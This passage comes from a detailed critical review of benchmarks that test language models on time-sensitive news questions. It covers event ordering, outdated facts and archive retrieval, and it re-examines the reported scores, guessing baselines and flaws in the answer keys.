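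They also describe ordering three events as much harder than comparing two, but most of the difference comes from guessing, which succeeds more often with two events. If a model knows the order in a share *k* of the questions and guesses in the rest, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 when comparing two events, assuming it ignores the third option, and *k* + (1 − *k*)/6 when ordering three. With the hybrid search, the larger open model Qwen2.5-32B scored 54.8% on comparing and 25.9% on ordering. These scores give a *k* of 10% and 11%, so by this measure it was about equally bad at both.

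Some models did worse than guessing. Llama 3.1-8B ordered only 2% to 3% of the triples correctly, probably because of a formatting problem. Under the formula that Wei and colleagues print, an answer must match the key exactly, except for capitalization and spaces at either end. "A, C, B" would be marked wrong if the key is "A,C,B", because of the spaces after the commas.

On the four-option questions about a stated time or a position in a sequence, very different models got similar scores. Wei and colleagues conclude that the search matters more than the model on these questions. But switching between the three search methods changed each model's score on the full set by less than three points. The methods may have found mostly the same passages, or the models may not have needed the passages to answer. For example, one question asks who reaffirmed their support for Netanyahu. The wrong options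 are Barack Obama and Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and two officials in Obama's government, so anyone who knows a little American politics would choose Jeb Bush and Ted Cruz. Testing the models without the articles would have shown how common such questions are.

### Partial credit, and a model that scored both 80% and 8%

GPT-4o scored 10.6%, 15.0% and 20.0% on computing durations, depending on the search method. Qwen2.5-32B, a much weaker model by most measures, scored between 79.5% and 86.6%. Part of the explanation is that GPT-4o answered 30 hand-checked questions, while Qwen2.5-32B answered the full 1,800. Qwen2.5-14B answered both sets, and its results show that the difference has little to do with the models. It scored between 70.8% and 79.8% on the full set and between 4.0% and 9.6% on the hand-checked one.

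Chance can't explain a drop like that, even with 30 questions. The scoring makes it stranger still. For dates and durations, Wei and colleagues use an F1 score, which measures how many words the answer and the key have in common. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the answer's words that are in the key and the share of the key's words that are in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

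If the key is "8 days" and the model answers "9 days", the wrong answer gets half a point because one of the two words matches. So a model that always answered with a number of days would score at least 50% whenever the key was also in days. An average of 8% means that most answers shared no words with the key.

The prompt may have caused the low scores. The correct answer is a duration, such as "2 days" or "9 months", but the four acceptable formats listed in the instructions are all dates or times, such as "March 9, 2020". A model that follows the instructions answers with a date and scores zero. This wouldn't explain the high scores on the full set if the instructions were the same, so the prompt or the format of the answer key probably changed between the two runs. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's 10% to 20% is not evidence that it can't do simple subtraction, such as 27 minus 19.

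Partial credit also makes high scores hard to interpret. A model that always answered in days and got the number right about 60% of the time would match Qwen2.5-14B's 79.8% on the full set. On the task of dating an event, answering "March 5, 2015" when the correct date is "March 3, 2015" earns two thirds of a point because two of the three words match. The month and year are usually easy, since a story lasts a month at most. If GPT-4o always got those right, its 80.6% would mean that it named the correct day for only 42% of the events. The real figure could be anywhere between 42% and about 80%.

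### Four right against seven

The hand-checked set has more trustworthy answers but only 29 or 30 questions per task. Wei and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions from small differences in it. They write that GPT-4o's ordering score was over 10% lower with the hybrid search than with the other two, and take this as a sign that accurate retrieval is crucial. In whole questions, the scores are:

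| Ordering three events | Questions | Matching words | Comparing meaning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 7 right | 7 right | 4 right |
| o3-mini | 29 | 8 right | 7 right | 8 right |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29 | 5 right | 5 right | 6 right |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3,758 | 26.1% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

A score of 4 out of 29 is compatible with a wide range of true abilities. One standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% interval is

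(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This gives roughly 5% to 31% for 4 out of 29 and 12% to 42% for 7 out of 29, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

Overlapping intervals alone don't rule out a real difference, especially as GPT-4o answered the same 29 questions each time. A better test looks at the questions where the result changed. Wei and colleagues give only totals, but their conclusion has the most support if three answers went from right to wrong with the hybrid search and none went from wrong to right. If the search made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Any other combination that fits the totals of 4 and 7 is even weaker evidence.

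With separate questions for each search method, a test would need about 240 questions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 24% and 14%. The full set has more than enough, and hybrid search was the best of the three methods on it for Qwen2.5-14B. Search by meaning did worst on the ordering task for all eight models that Wei and colleagues ran on the full set, by up to about three points. The choice of search method therefore probably has a small effect.

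The best score for comparing two events on the hand-checked set, o3-mini's 63.33% (19 out of 30), has the same problem. Its interval is about 46% to 78%, which includes the 50% that a model would average by picking one of the two events at random, if the correct answer is never "almost the same time". The best full-set score, 57.9% for the million-token version of Qwen2.5-14B, is lower but is much better evidence of some skill because it comes from 1,800 questions.

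### Ordering with the text at hand

The Wikidata part of *TIME* gives a first indication of how much difficulty remains when models don't have to search for the events. DeepSeek-V3 turned dated facts about people and institutions into a connected text of about 1,300 tokens. The model being tested is given the whole text and must put eight facts in order.

The eight facts have 40,320 possible orders, so a guess would almost never be right. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before they answer, each got 10 of the 30 hand-checked questions exactly right, and GPT-4o got six. With three news events, where a guess is right one time in six, o3-mini got 8 out of 29 at best. The models could put dated events in order, but in the news task they also had to deal with a search that may miss the evidence, events only days apart, and an answer key based on publication dates.

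A longer text made ordering harder even without a search. In the part of *TIME* with chat conversations, which run to about 21,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 ordered eight events correctly in 3 of 30 cases and GPT-4o in none. The speakers often say things like "last Saturday", which a reader has to work out from the date of the conversation, much like the "a week ago" in the ferry article about the director's resignation. (For o3-mini, the paper has 10% in its main results and 0% in its appendix.)

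### Lists of events a model already knows

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had GPT-4.1 order historical events from memory, without any source text. Its exact-order score was low for 10 events and zero for 20, but its orderings stayed close to the true ones. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, was 0.96 for both 10 and 20 events.

The correlation can be turned into a typical error. With *d* as the number of places by which an event is off,

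ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For 20 events and a ρ of 0.96, the squared rank differences add up to about 53, or 2.7 per event, so a typical event is one or two places from its correct position. Putting a list of that length in the correct order took about eight swaps on average. The experiments had no lists of three events, but with its 94% accuracy on pairs, GPT-4.1 would order three events correctly about 83% of the time if pairs were independent, which is almost three times the best score on TIME-News.

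The comparison is a little unfair because the historical events were all from different years, while TCELongBench's news events are less than six days apart on average. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested the effect of spacing with events mostly 50 to 200 years apart. The exact-order score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for five events and from 0.10 to 0.20 for ten. They read this as an improvement, but with 20 lists of each length, each gain amounts to two more lists in the correct order. For 15 or more events, the score was zero even with the wide spacing.

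Letting the model reason for longer made much more difference. GPT-5 was perfect at medium or high reasoning effort, but at low or minimal effort it got worse on longer lists, as the earlier models did. So ordering events with known dates is probably not the hard part of a question about news for a current model with time to reason.

### When the order of the list gives the answer away

News articles often don't give a date for an event, so readers have to work out the order from words such as "earlier" or "had already". Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 360 short English narratives that they wrote. Most are personal stories set in Bangladesh, and only 22 mention a year or a day of the month. The typical narrative has 241 words and 17 events. Five models received each text with a list of its events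 and had to fill in a grid with the relation between every pair, choosing from 13 options such as "before", "during" and "overlaps".

A program that always answers "before" would be right on 60.7% of the pairs. No model matched that baseline. The best, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 45.2%, and GPT-6-Luna scored 35.0%. Much of the shortfall comes from the format, since one symbol too many or too few makes a whole row of the grid unreadable. GPT-6-Luna's readable rows covered only 48% of the pairs, but it scored 72.8% on those, against 62.0% for the baseline. When Sakhawat and colleagues recovered what they could from the broken rows, DeepSeek's total score rose to about the baseline's level.

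Even 72.8% is hard to interpret, because the order of the list is a clue to the answer. People mostly tell a story in the order it happened, and the event lists mostly follow the order of the telling, matching it for 93.3% of the pairs. A model could therefore do well by assuming that whatever comes first on the list happened first. The models did worst on flashbacks, where that assumption fails because the later event comes first both in the text and on the list. They may have been copying the order, or flashbacks may be harder to understand. Shuffling the lists would separate the two explanations.

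GPT-6-Luna was also less accurate on narratives with more events. It was right on 80% of the pairs it answered in narratives with 8 to 15 events, but only 59% in those with more than 40. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which gives contradictory relations for 32 of the 360 narratives.

Because "before" is overrepresented, Sakhawat and colleagues used a score that gives each of the 13 relations equal weight. DeepSeek scored 0.270, and the program that always answers "before" scored 0.058.

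### Remembering where something stood in a novel

A model might also order events without using dates, by tracking where each one appeared in its prompt. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 on this in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*. The prompt contained Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens long, without chapter numbers or dates. It ended with two 50-word extracts, and the model had to tell which came earlier in the book.

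Both models' accuracy was close to chance when the extracts were near each other, and at least 70% when they were far apart. The 97 people who had recently finished the book did about as well, although the larger model outperformed them on extracts 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroys the plot, and the models did about as well as before, so knowing the plot was not the main reason for their performance. The researchers traced the ability to a single attention head, one of many small components that move information between parts of the prompt. When an extract is repeated, this head retrieves a signal of roughly where the extract first appeared.

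However, the order of the text can differ from the order of events, as it does in a novel with flashbacks and in news archives, which are usually sorted by publication date. A model that read a whole story in order of publication and relied on position would make the same mistakes as a sort by publication date, and those mistakes would be marked correct under TCELongBench's answer key. The model could therefore earn points on the ordering questions without using any dates. But TCELongBench's events are close together compared with those in a 93,000-token novel, so position would probably be a weak signal for models like these.

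## StreamBench: several stories mixed in one week of news

Each question in TCELongBench and TIME-News comes with articles from a single story, so a model never has to work out which story an article belongs to. StreamBench puts articles about many events into one prompt, in date order and without labels, and asks questions such as how an event ended or who holds a post now. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, presented it at the data-mining conference KDD. (An unrelated benchmark from 2024, also called *StreamBench*, tests whether language agents improve with feedback.)

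To find out why models fail on such a mixture, Lee and colleagues gave each model the articles alone and then the same articles with a sheet of key facts about every event. The sheet raised small models' scores by up to 9.63 points, but it slightly worsened answers to questions about the most recent development. The gain is hard to interpret because the correct answers come from the same facts as the sheet.

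### Six big stories in seven-day windows

| Story | Period | Events | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| California fires | January 2024 – November 2025 | 113 | 768 |
| Martial law in South Korea | June 2024 – November 2025 | 108 | 1,135 |
| US presidential election of 2024 | January 2024 – November 2025 | 111 | 724 |
| Summer Olympics | April – December 2016 | 35 | 977 |
| Israeli–Palestinian conflict | January – December 2016 | 45 | 387 |
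| US presidential election of 2016 | January – December 2016 | 193 | 11,363 |

These stories are much larger than those in TCELongBench, which have 29 articles on average. Lee and colleagues divide the six stories into 200 topics and 605 events. The Republican debates and the Iowa caucus, for example, are separate events within an election. The 2016 election has 74% of the 15,354 articles, but a prompt includes at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 articles per event, depending on the version of the test.

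A prompt covers a seven-day window of news. The window moves forward one day at a time, so an article can appear in up to seven windows.

The questions are multiple choice with four options. Lee and colleagues recorded key facts about each event, such as the people involved, the location and the result, and then generated questions with one of those facts as the answer. GPT-4o checked 1,483 questions against a list of rules and accepted 1,087. Of these, 623 ask for the result of an event. The other 464 follow a person, place or status over time, for example by asking who currently holds an office.

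### Two fires at once

Two overlapping wildfires from the summer of 2021 show why a mixed week of news is difficult. They are not in StreamBench, whose fire story starts in 2024. The Dixie Fire started in Northern California on 13 July and burned until 25 October. The Bootleg Fire in southern Oregon had started a week earlier and burned until mid-August.

Suppose somebody asks at the end of July how large the Dixie Fire is. The week's articles may give half a dozen figures, each correct on its day, but only the newest answers the question. The older figures outnumber it, and a model may pick one of them. A model could also mistake which fire a paragraph is about and report, for example, the 408 buildings destroyed by the Bootleg Fire instead of the 1,329 destroyed by the Dixie Fire.

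The attention formula from the beginning of the report shows how several old figures can together outweigh the newest one. If the newest report has a weight of 100 and four older ones have 40 each, the newest gets 100/260, or 38%, of the attention, even though it matches the question better than any single older report. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, derive this effect for a very small model with one layer. In five real models, they also found that attention shifted towards old values when a prompt included updates to the same item.

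StreamBench measures the second difficulty more directly with a separate task, in which the model assigns each new article to an existing topic or starts a new one. A score of 100 means every article is grouped correctly. Models with one to four billion parameters averaged 86.0 with one article per event and 68.0 with ten, while models with 70 billion or more stayed between 82 and 87.

The small models' results varied widely around their average. Gemma-3-4B, the newest of the four, improved slightly as articles were added. Gemma-2-2B fell furthest, from about 93 to 49 on the 2016 stories. Some of that drop may be due to missing text, because its 8,192-token window holds only about ten 600-word articles, and Lee and colleagues shorten prompts that don't fit.

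### The same question with and without a fact sheet

The test for the cause of a failure has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from the articles in the window.
2. It answers the same question from the same articles plus a fact sheet, which lists the people, location, result and other attributes of each event. Lee and colleagues call this a "structural cue".
3. The difference between the two scores is taken as the part of the problem due to scattered information. The errors that remain with the sheet are put down mainly to reasoning.

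The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over four small models and three large ones.

| Articles per event | Small models, articles only | Small models, with the sheet | Large models, articles only | Large models, with the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1 | 81.7 | 87.4 | 94.9 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| 10 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 91.4 | 95.0 |

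The sheet helped at every size, by 5.35 to 9.63 points for the small models and 3.14 to 7.51 for the large ones. Lee and colleagues report that the large models averaged 94 to 97% with the sheet, though the lowest single result was 90.6%, for Llama-3.1-70B on the recent stories with ten articles per event.

Accuracy hardly falls as articles are added, though it should if older reports were drowning out the newest one. Going from one article per event to three helps both groups, and after that the scores change by less than two points. Lee and colleagues point out that extra articles also add support for the right answer, so the two effects may cancel out. In addition, more than half of the questions ask for the result of an event, where there may be no older answer to confuse with the right one.

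Lee and colleagues then tested two of the models with two simpler kinds of help. One was plain retrieval, which keeps only the articles whose meaning is close enough to the question. The other was a list of the facts on the sheet, not grouped by event.

| What the model gets | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| All articles in the window | 80.3 | 89.7 |
| Retrieved articles only | 82.4 | 90.2 |
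| Key facts as a flat list | 85.3 | 92.4 |
| Key facts grouped by event | 88.3 | 95.3 |

Retrieval raised the small model's score by 2.1 points and the large model's by 0.5. Such small gains are unsurprising, because the search can only remove articles from a week of news that the model already has in its prompt. They are little evidence of how much retrieval would help with a whole archive, where a model without it would see almost none of the articles.

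Lee and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the improvement comes mostly from organisation, but the results don't quite support "mostly". For Gemma-2-2B, giving the model the right facts in a short, flat list accounts for 5.0 of the 8.0 points gained, and grouping them accounts for the other 3.0. For Qwen2.5-72B, the list accounts for 2.7 points and the grouping for 2.9.

### Questions about the present

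The sheet helped most with questions that require collecting facts from several places. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on counting questions, such as how many ceasefire violations occurred, and by 7.8 points on questions about whether one event came before another.

Questions about who currently holds a post remained difficult, with a 21% error rate even with the sheet. In one example, the question is who the current Israeli deputy defence minister is. The sheet lists Avi Dichter, Tzachi Hanegbi, Eli Ben-Dahan and Yoav Galant among the people in the relevant events. The right answer is Ben-Dahan, but the model chose Dichter, who appears in an earlier event.

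Lee and colleagues interpret this as a failure to compare dates, but it could also be a failure to match a person to an office, because the sheet gives four names without their titles. An article that calls Ben-Dahan the deputy defence minister would answer the question without any dates. To test whether a model uses the latest report, a question needs an answer that changed during the window, and the articles need to name both the old and new officeholders.

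Lee and colleagues also write that the limitation holds for models of all sizes, and cite a 4.3% error rate for Mistral-Large, the largest model they tested. But Mistral-Large got about 3.9% of all questions wrong with the sheet, so questions about the current state were only slightly harder for it than the others. The 21% seems to come mainly from the smaller models.

Accuracy on questions about the most recent update fell by 3.7 points with the sheet. Lee and colleagues suggest that a clearer view of each event gives the model more candidates to choose from. This is plausible, since a list of results from eight events contains eight possible latest updates. The drop may also be partly chance. If the 464 questions about people, places and status were divided evenly among their four types, each type would have 116 questions, and 3.7 points would be about four of them.

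### What the fact sheet may give away

A question might ask for the result of an event, and the sheet has a "Result" field for that event. The answer key was built from these fields, so the model may only have to find the event on the sheet and read off the answer. The gain would then measure how much easier it is to read a short list than many articles. That is a real advantage, but it is little evidence of whether the model had trouble telling events apart.

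One experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Lee and colleagues removed one field at a time from the sheet. Removing the results lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 95.3% to 94.8%. Questions about results make up 57% of the benchmark, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the models were just copying that field. However, the same information may also appear in another field, such as an event's attributes. A better test would remove every mention of each question's right answer from the sheet.

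The sheet may also contain facts that are missing from the articles in the prompt. Lee and colleagues compiled it from complete information about each event, which they acknowledge nobody has while the news is still coming in. With one article per event, the chosen article may not mention the answer, while the sheet still does. This would explain why the gain is largest with one article, for small and large models alike, and why the scores without the sheet rise as soon as there are three. For models with a short window, the sheet could also restore facts from text that had been cut. In both cases the model was missing information, and better organisation of the articles would not have helped.

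The test sample is also smaller than it looks, because neighbouring windows share six of their seven days and the same question recurs in several windows with mostly the same articles. A model that answers it correctly in one window will probably do so in the next. Any significance test that counts these answers as separate observations overstates how certain the results are.

Three members of the team checked a random sample of 108 questions, all of which GPT-4o had approved. They agreed with the approval in 83.3%, 80.6% and 80.6% of cases, so each would have rejected about one question in five. They attributed the disagreements to borderline cases, such as wording that gives away the answer, and not to factual errors. The scores are consistent with that, since Mistral-Large could hardly score 96% if one answer in five in the key were wrong. The faulty questions are probably too easy rather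 than impossible, which pushes scores up. A check by people outside the team would be more convincing.

StreamBench has no condition without the articles, so it doesn't measure memory directly. Comparing the two sets of stories gives a rough idea, because the models' training data mostly ends between late 2023 and the middle of 2024, so it could include the 2016 news but not most of the recent news. Without the sheet, the large models scored 2 to 4 points higher on the 2016 stories, while the small models scored 3 to 5 points higher on the recent ones. Larger models remember more, so memory may have added a few points to their scores on the 2016 stories. But the stories also differ in other ways, and questions about elections and Olympic Games may simply be easier for large models.

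All three large models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large, date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published StreamBench scores for a stronger model. The large models were only about five points short of the maximum with the sheet and about nine without it, so a model from late 2026 would probably come close to the maximum.

### One outdated passage next to the right one

StreamBench mixes old and new reports in the proportions found in the news, so it can't show how much harm one outdated fact does. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured that harm directly, using Wikipedia instead of news.

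They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting with those of June and July 2024, and used software to find the sentences that had changed. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by people, filtered out edits that changed no fact. Larger models then wrote a question about each remaining change, along with its current and outdated answers. This produced 96,124 questions, of which 10,000 served as the test.

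Each prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prioritize the newest information. A right answer earns one point, saying "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses one point. In the comparison below, the model always gets three passages, including the right one. In the first case, the other two are irrelevant. In the second case, one of the other two is the outdated version.

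| Model (all from 2024) | Right answers, % | Wrong answers, % | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no outdated passage | 93.0 | 4.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one outdated passage | 81.1 | 14.1 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no outdated passage | 89.4 | 4.9 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one outdated passage | 66.9 | 18.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no outdated passage | 77.2 | 4.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one outdated passage | 54.5 | 19.9 | 34.6 |

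Ouyang and colleagues summarise this as a performance drop of at least 20%. The figure is for the combined score, which falls by two points when a wrong answer replaces a right one. Llama 3.1 70B lost 21.7 points on that score but only 11.9 points in right answers. Adding up to six irrelevant passages changed this model's score by less than two points, so length was not the problem.

The order of the passages also affected scores, in opposite directions for different models. When the prompt contained only the correct passage and an outdated one, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.9 with the newer passage first and 61.0 with it last, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.8 and 61.5. Position had this large an effect even though the prompt gave both models the dates and told them to use them. StreamBench always puts the newest articles last, which suits a model like Qwen 2.5 7B and may make a model like Llama 3.1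 70B look worse at using recent news than it is.

Leaving out old passages at the search stage can also leave out correct ones. When Ouyang and colleagues used a search engine that ignored dates, the first five results included an outdated document for 88% of the questions and a correct one for 87%. Favouring recent documents reduced these figures to 50% and 70%.

These losses may be larger or smaller in news. Ouyang and colleagues note that their outdated passages are mostly earlier versions of the same article, and so almost identical to the current ones. Two versions of a Wikipedia sentence may differ by a single number. In a news archive, Friday's report on a fire differs from Tuesday's in much more than the acreage, and often repeats the older figure to show how far the fire has spread. That gives a model more clues about which figure is current, but news also has many old reports for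 each new one.

A later paper, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), supports this finding with the same kind of swap on synthetic data, using two Qwen models. Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one, at the same prompt length, made both models less accurate, and every answer that turned wrong gave the obsolete value.

### Superseded facts and newer models

Models have improved at the simplest form of the task, in which one item is updated many times and the question asks for its last value. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that accuracy fell steadily towards zero as old values accumulated, even though the final values came right before the question. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (March 2026) reported that earlier information interfered with the recall of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. But when Guo and colleagues gave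 models 256 old values and one current one, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly. The older GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of them.

Strong models still get many questions wrong on harder versions. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, including warehouse logs in which parcels move between numbered slots, and asked what a slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state instead of the history. One missed move in these logs can make every later state wrong. A news archive in which a minister changes twice in a year is much simpler, so this result gives no reason to expect current models to fail StreamBench's questions.

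The OAKS benchmark, from *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is closer to StreamBench's sliding window. It splits synthetic texts and 39 novels into chunks of 2,000 tokens, and the model answers the same questions after each chunk. The right answer changes 4.7 times on average. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, was right 66.3% of the time on the synthetic texts and 75.5% on the novels. Repeating the questions shows whether a model keeps an outdated answer or drops a correct one without reason, and Kim and colleagues found models with each tendency. StreamBench also repeats questions in successive windows, but Lee and colleagues score each window separately, so their scores don't distinguish the two mistakes.

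Publication dates may not be enough for a model to recognize that a fact has lapsed. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected recommendations and rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy that official bodies later reversed. For 50 of them, they gave models the same old document with two question dates, one before the reversal and one after. With dates alone, the models changed their answers only a little. When the prompt stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

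News articles rarely come with such a statement. In the ferry archive, article C does, because it is a correction that gives both the old toll and the new one. Article B just gives a higher toll than article A. A reader infers that the higher toll replaces the earlier one, but the experiment suggests that some models don't reliably infer this from dates. GPT-5.5, a newer model, abandoned 74 of 83 medical answers that it had got right with no document when it was given a single outdated one. In that test, however, the model had no newer document to compare with the old one, whereas in a week of news it usually would.

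The multiple-choice format may also hide some mistakes of this kind. On another benchmark, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it chose from options or answered in its own words. But 82.1% of its wrong answers were outdated when it used its own words, compared with 29.4% when it had options. If the outdated answer is not among the options, a model that would have given it has to choose another, which may be the right one. Lee and colleagues chose wrong options that are plausible and equally specific, but their rules don't require including the outdated answer.

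Results from Bangladeshi customs law suggest the same thing. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on rules that later rules had amended. With the relevant documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2 got 91.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 75.3% when it had to write out which rate or rule applied on a given date. When the prompt also included a confident statement of the wrong version, no model got more than 28% right. The tasks differ in more than their format, so the gap is only suggestive. It is still a reason to repeat StreamBench's questions about the present without the answer options and count how many wrong answers were once true.

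## ArchivalQA and ChronoQA: finding the right article among years of news

Unlike StreamBench's week of news, twenty years of a newspaper do not fit into a prompt. In *TempRetriever*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) split the New York Times collection into 19,851,114 passages of 100 words. That is up to two billion words, or about 2,600 prompts of a million tokens. (The earlier figure of 1,400 prompts assumed 600 words an article, but these articles average closer to 1,100.) If a system gives a model only the ten top-ranked passages, the model sees one passage in two million. If the right passage isn't among the ten, the model has to answer from memory or guess.

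ArchivalQA and ChronoQA both contain questions about news archives that span years. ArchivalQA tries to remove questions whose answers depend on the date, while ChronoQA keeps them and gives each one a question date.

### Half a million questions from the New York Times

Wang, Jatowt and Yoshikawa (2022) built *ArchivalQA* from New York Times articles published from January 1987 to June 2007. They found about half of the articles by searching for 2,976 events listed on Wikipedia's year pages, and picked the rest at random so that the questions would also cover minor matters. T5, a small language model, then took each name, date or number in a paragraph as an answer and wrote a question for it. This produced 6.4 million questions, of which 532,444 remained after filtering.

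The largest filter removed what Wang and colleagues call temporally ambiguous questions, which have different correct answers at different times. One example is "How many countries are in the World Trade Organization?", with 142 as the listed answer. That was true for a few months in 2001, until China joined as the 143rd member in December. Another is how many people a car bomb killed in Baghdad, which depends on the bombing.

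To find such questions, Wang and colleagues labelled 5,500 questions by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was right about 82% of the time, and it removed 1,823,880 questions, 63% of those it checked. Even allowing for its mistakes, a question written from one article often makes little sense without that article's date.

Some questions could be repaired by replacing relative time expressions with dates. Software used the article's publication date to work out that "last year" meant 1996 in the question "How many votes did President Clinton have in New Jersey last year?" It treated answers the same way, so "yesterday" in an article of 16 June 1993 became 15 June 1993. TCELongBench left out this step, which is why its answer key has publication dates. The repair works only when there is a time expression to replace, and the question about the World Trade Organization has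 none.

Ten annotators read 10,000 questions that had passed the ambiguity filter and found 806 that were still temporally ambiguous and about 3,500 with other faults. Wang and colleagues trained a final filter on these labels, and in a test about 87% of the questions it approved were good. If that rate holds for the whole benchmark, about 70,000 of its questions are faulty.

One example question in the ArchivalQA paper asks what country President Bush sent 30,000 troops to. The listed answer is Somalia, where the elder Bush sent troops in 1992. But the archive also covers the younger Bush, who sent nearly 30,000 extra troops to Iraq in 2007, so a system that answers from an article about Iraq is marked wrong.

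### The same reader with different searches

The systems that Wang and colleagues tested are old, but their results show how much accuracy depends on the search. One system, which combined a word search with a small reading model, gave exactly the right answer to 10.2% of the questions when it searched Wikipedia and 54.3% when it searched the newspaper, so most of the questions are about things Wikipedia doesn't record.

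Wang and colleagues also made an easy set of questions, whose source paragraphs appeared in the first ten results of a word search, and a hard set, whose source paragraphs did not. A word-search system that also converts relative dates scored 61.8% on the easy questions and 29.9% on the hard ones. A system that searched by meaning scored 55.5% and 46.3%. Some of the hard questions may also be harder to read, but the second system's much smaller drop suggests that the search accounts for most of the difference.

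The word-search system scored lower on questions with a date (51.1%) than on questions without one (58.3%), although a date should make a question easier by narrowing the search. Wang and colleagues suggest that these systems treat a year like any other word.

### ChronoQA and its question dates

*A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoQA, which is built from Chinese news published between January 2019 and August 2024. GPT-4o-mini condensed about 350,000 texts into 294,696 short paragraphs of facts and dates. GPT-4o then wrote questions from these paragraphs, and the benchmark contains 5,176 of them.

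The question date in the example that Chen and colleagues print is 30 October 2024, two months after the archive ends, so the archive contains nothing that was still in the future. They sort the questions into three types:

| Type | Questions | Example | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 2,529 | Which team won the NBA Finals on 13 October 2020? | Find the report for a fixed time |
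| Relative | 736 | How many hours a week did the company LeEco introduce at the beginning of this year? | Work out the time from the question date, then find the report |
| Aggregate | 1,911 | Which took effect earlier, a new rule on mortgage rates or one on issuing securities abroad? | Find several reports and compare or combine them |

For 1,915 of the questions, the evidence is in more than one document. Chen and colleagues made these by joining simpler questions in one of two ways. In a parallel question, the parts are independent, so a system can look up the answers in any order. One such question asks how three stock indexes, the S&P 500, the Nasdaq and the Dow Jones, each did on 15 September 2023.

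In a series question, one part depends on the answer to another. For example, to answer how the Nasdaq performed on the opening day of the sixth Cross-Strait Youth Development Forum, a system first has to find out when the forum opened and then search for that day's Nasdaq report. A single search is unlikely to find both, because a stock-market report would be unlikely to mention the forum.

### Finding one passage, and finding several

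Most benchmarks on time score only the final answer. *TEMPO* (2026) points out that they don't penalize a system for using documents from 2020 to answer a question about 2010 if its answer happens to be right. ChronoQA lists the evidence passages for each question, so Chen and colleagues could score the search separately. The table gives recall, the percentage of evidence passages that appear among the first five or ten results.

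| Search method | All, first 5 | One document, first 5 | Several documents, first 5 | All, first 10 | One document, first 10 | Several documents, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 54.6 | 70.6 | 26.9 | 61.8 | 77.1 | 35.6 |
| With a date filter | 49.0 | 68.5 | 15.5 | 51.7 | 71.6 | 17.5 |
| With the question rewritten | 55.7 | 71.3 | 29.0 | 62.6 | 77.7 | 36.7 |
| With the question split into parts | 61.9 | 71.6 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 76.5 | 53.9 |

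Plain search found 70.6% of the evidence for single-document questions in its first five results, but only 26.9% for multi-document ones. This is probably because a question about two subjects matches passages about either one less well than a question about one subject would. Splitting the question into parts raised the multi-document figure to 45.2%, which supports this explanation. Needing two passages doesn't automatically lower recall, because recall counts each passage found.

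The scores seem to come from only about a tenth of the benchmark. Each single-document recall figure corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 327, which is about a tenth of the 3,261 single-document questions. The same reasoning suggests that 190 multi-document questions were used. The gain from splitting questions is large enough to trust with a sample of that size, but on single-document questions, plain search and rewriting the question differ by only two questions out of 327.

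Filtering out passages from the wrong period made the results worse, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. Many of the questions may not indicate a single period to filter by. The forum question doesn't name a date, and a question that compares two events needs passages from two different times. If the filter uses the wrong period, it also permanently removes the right passage.

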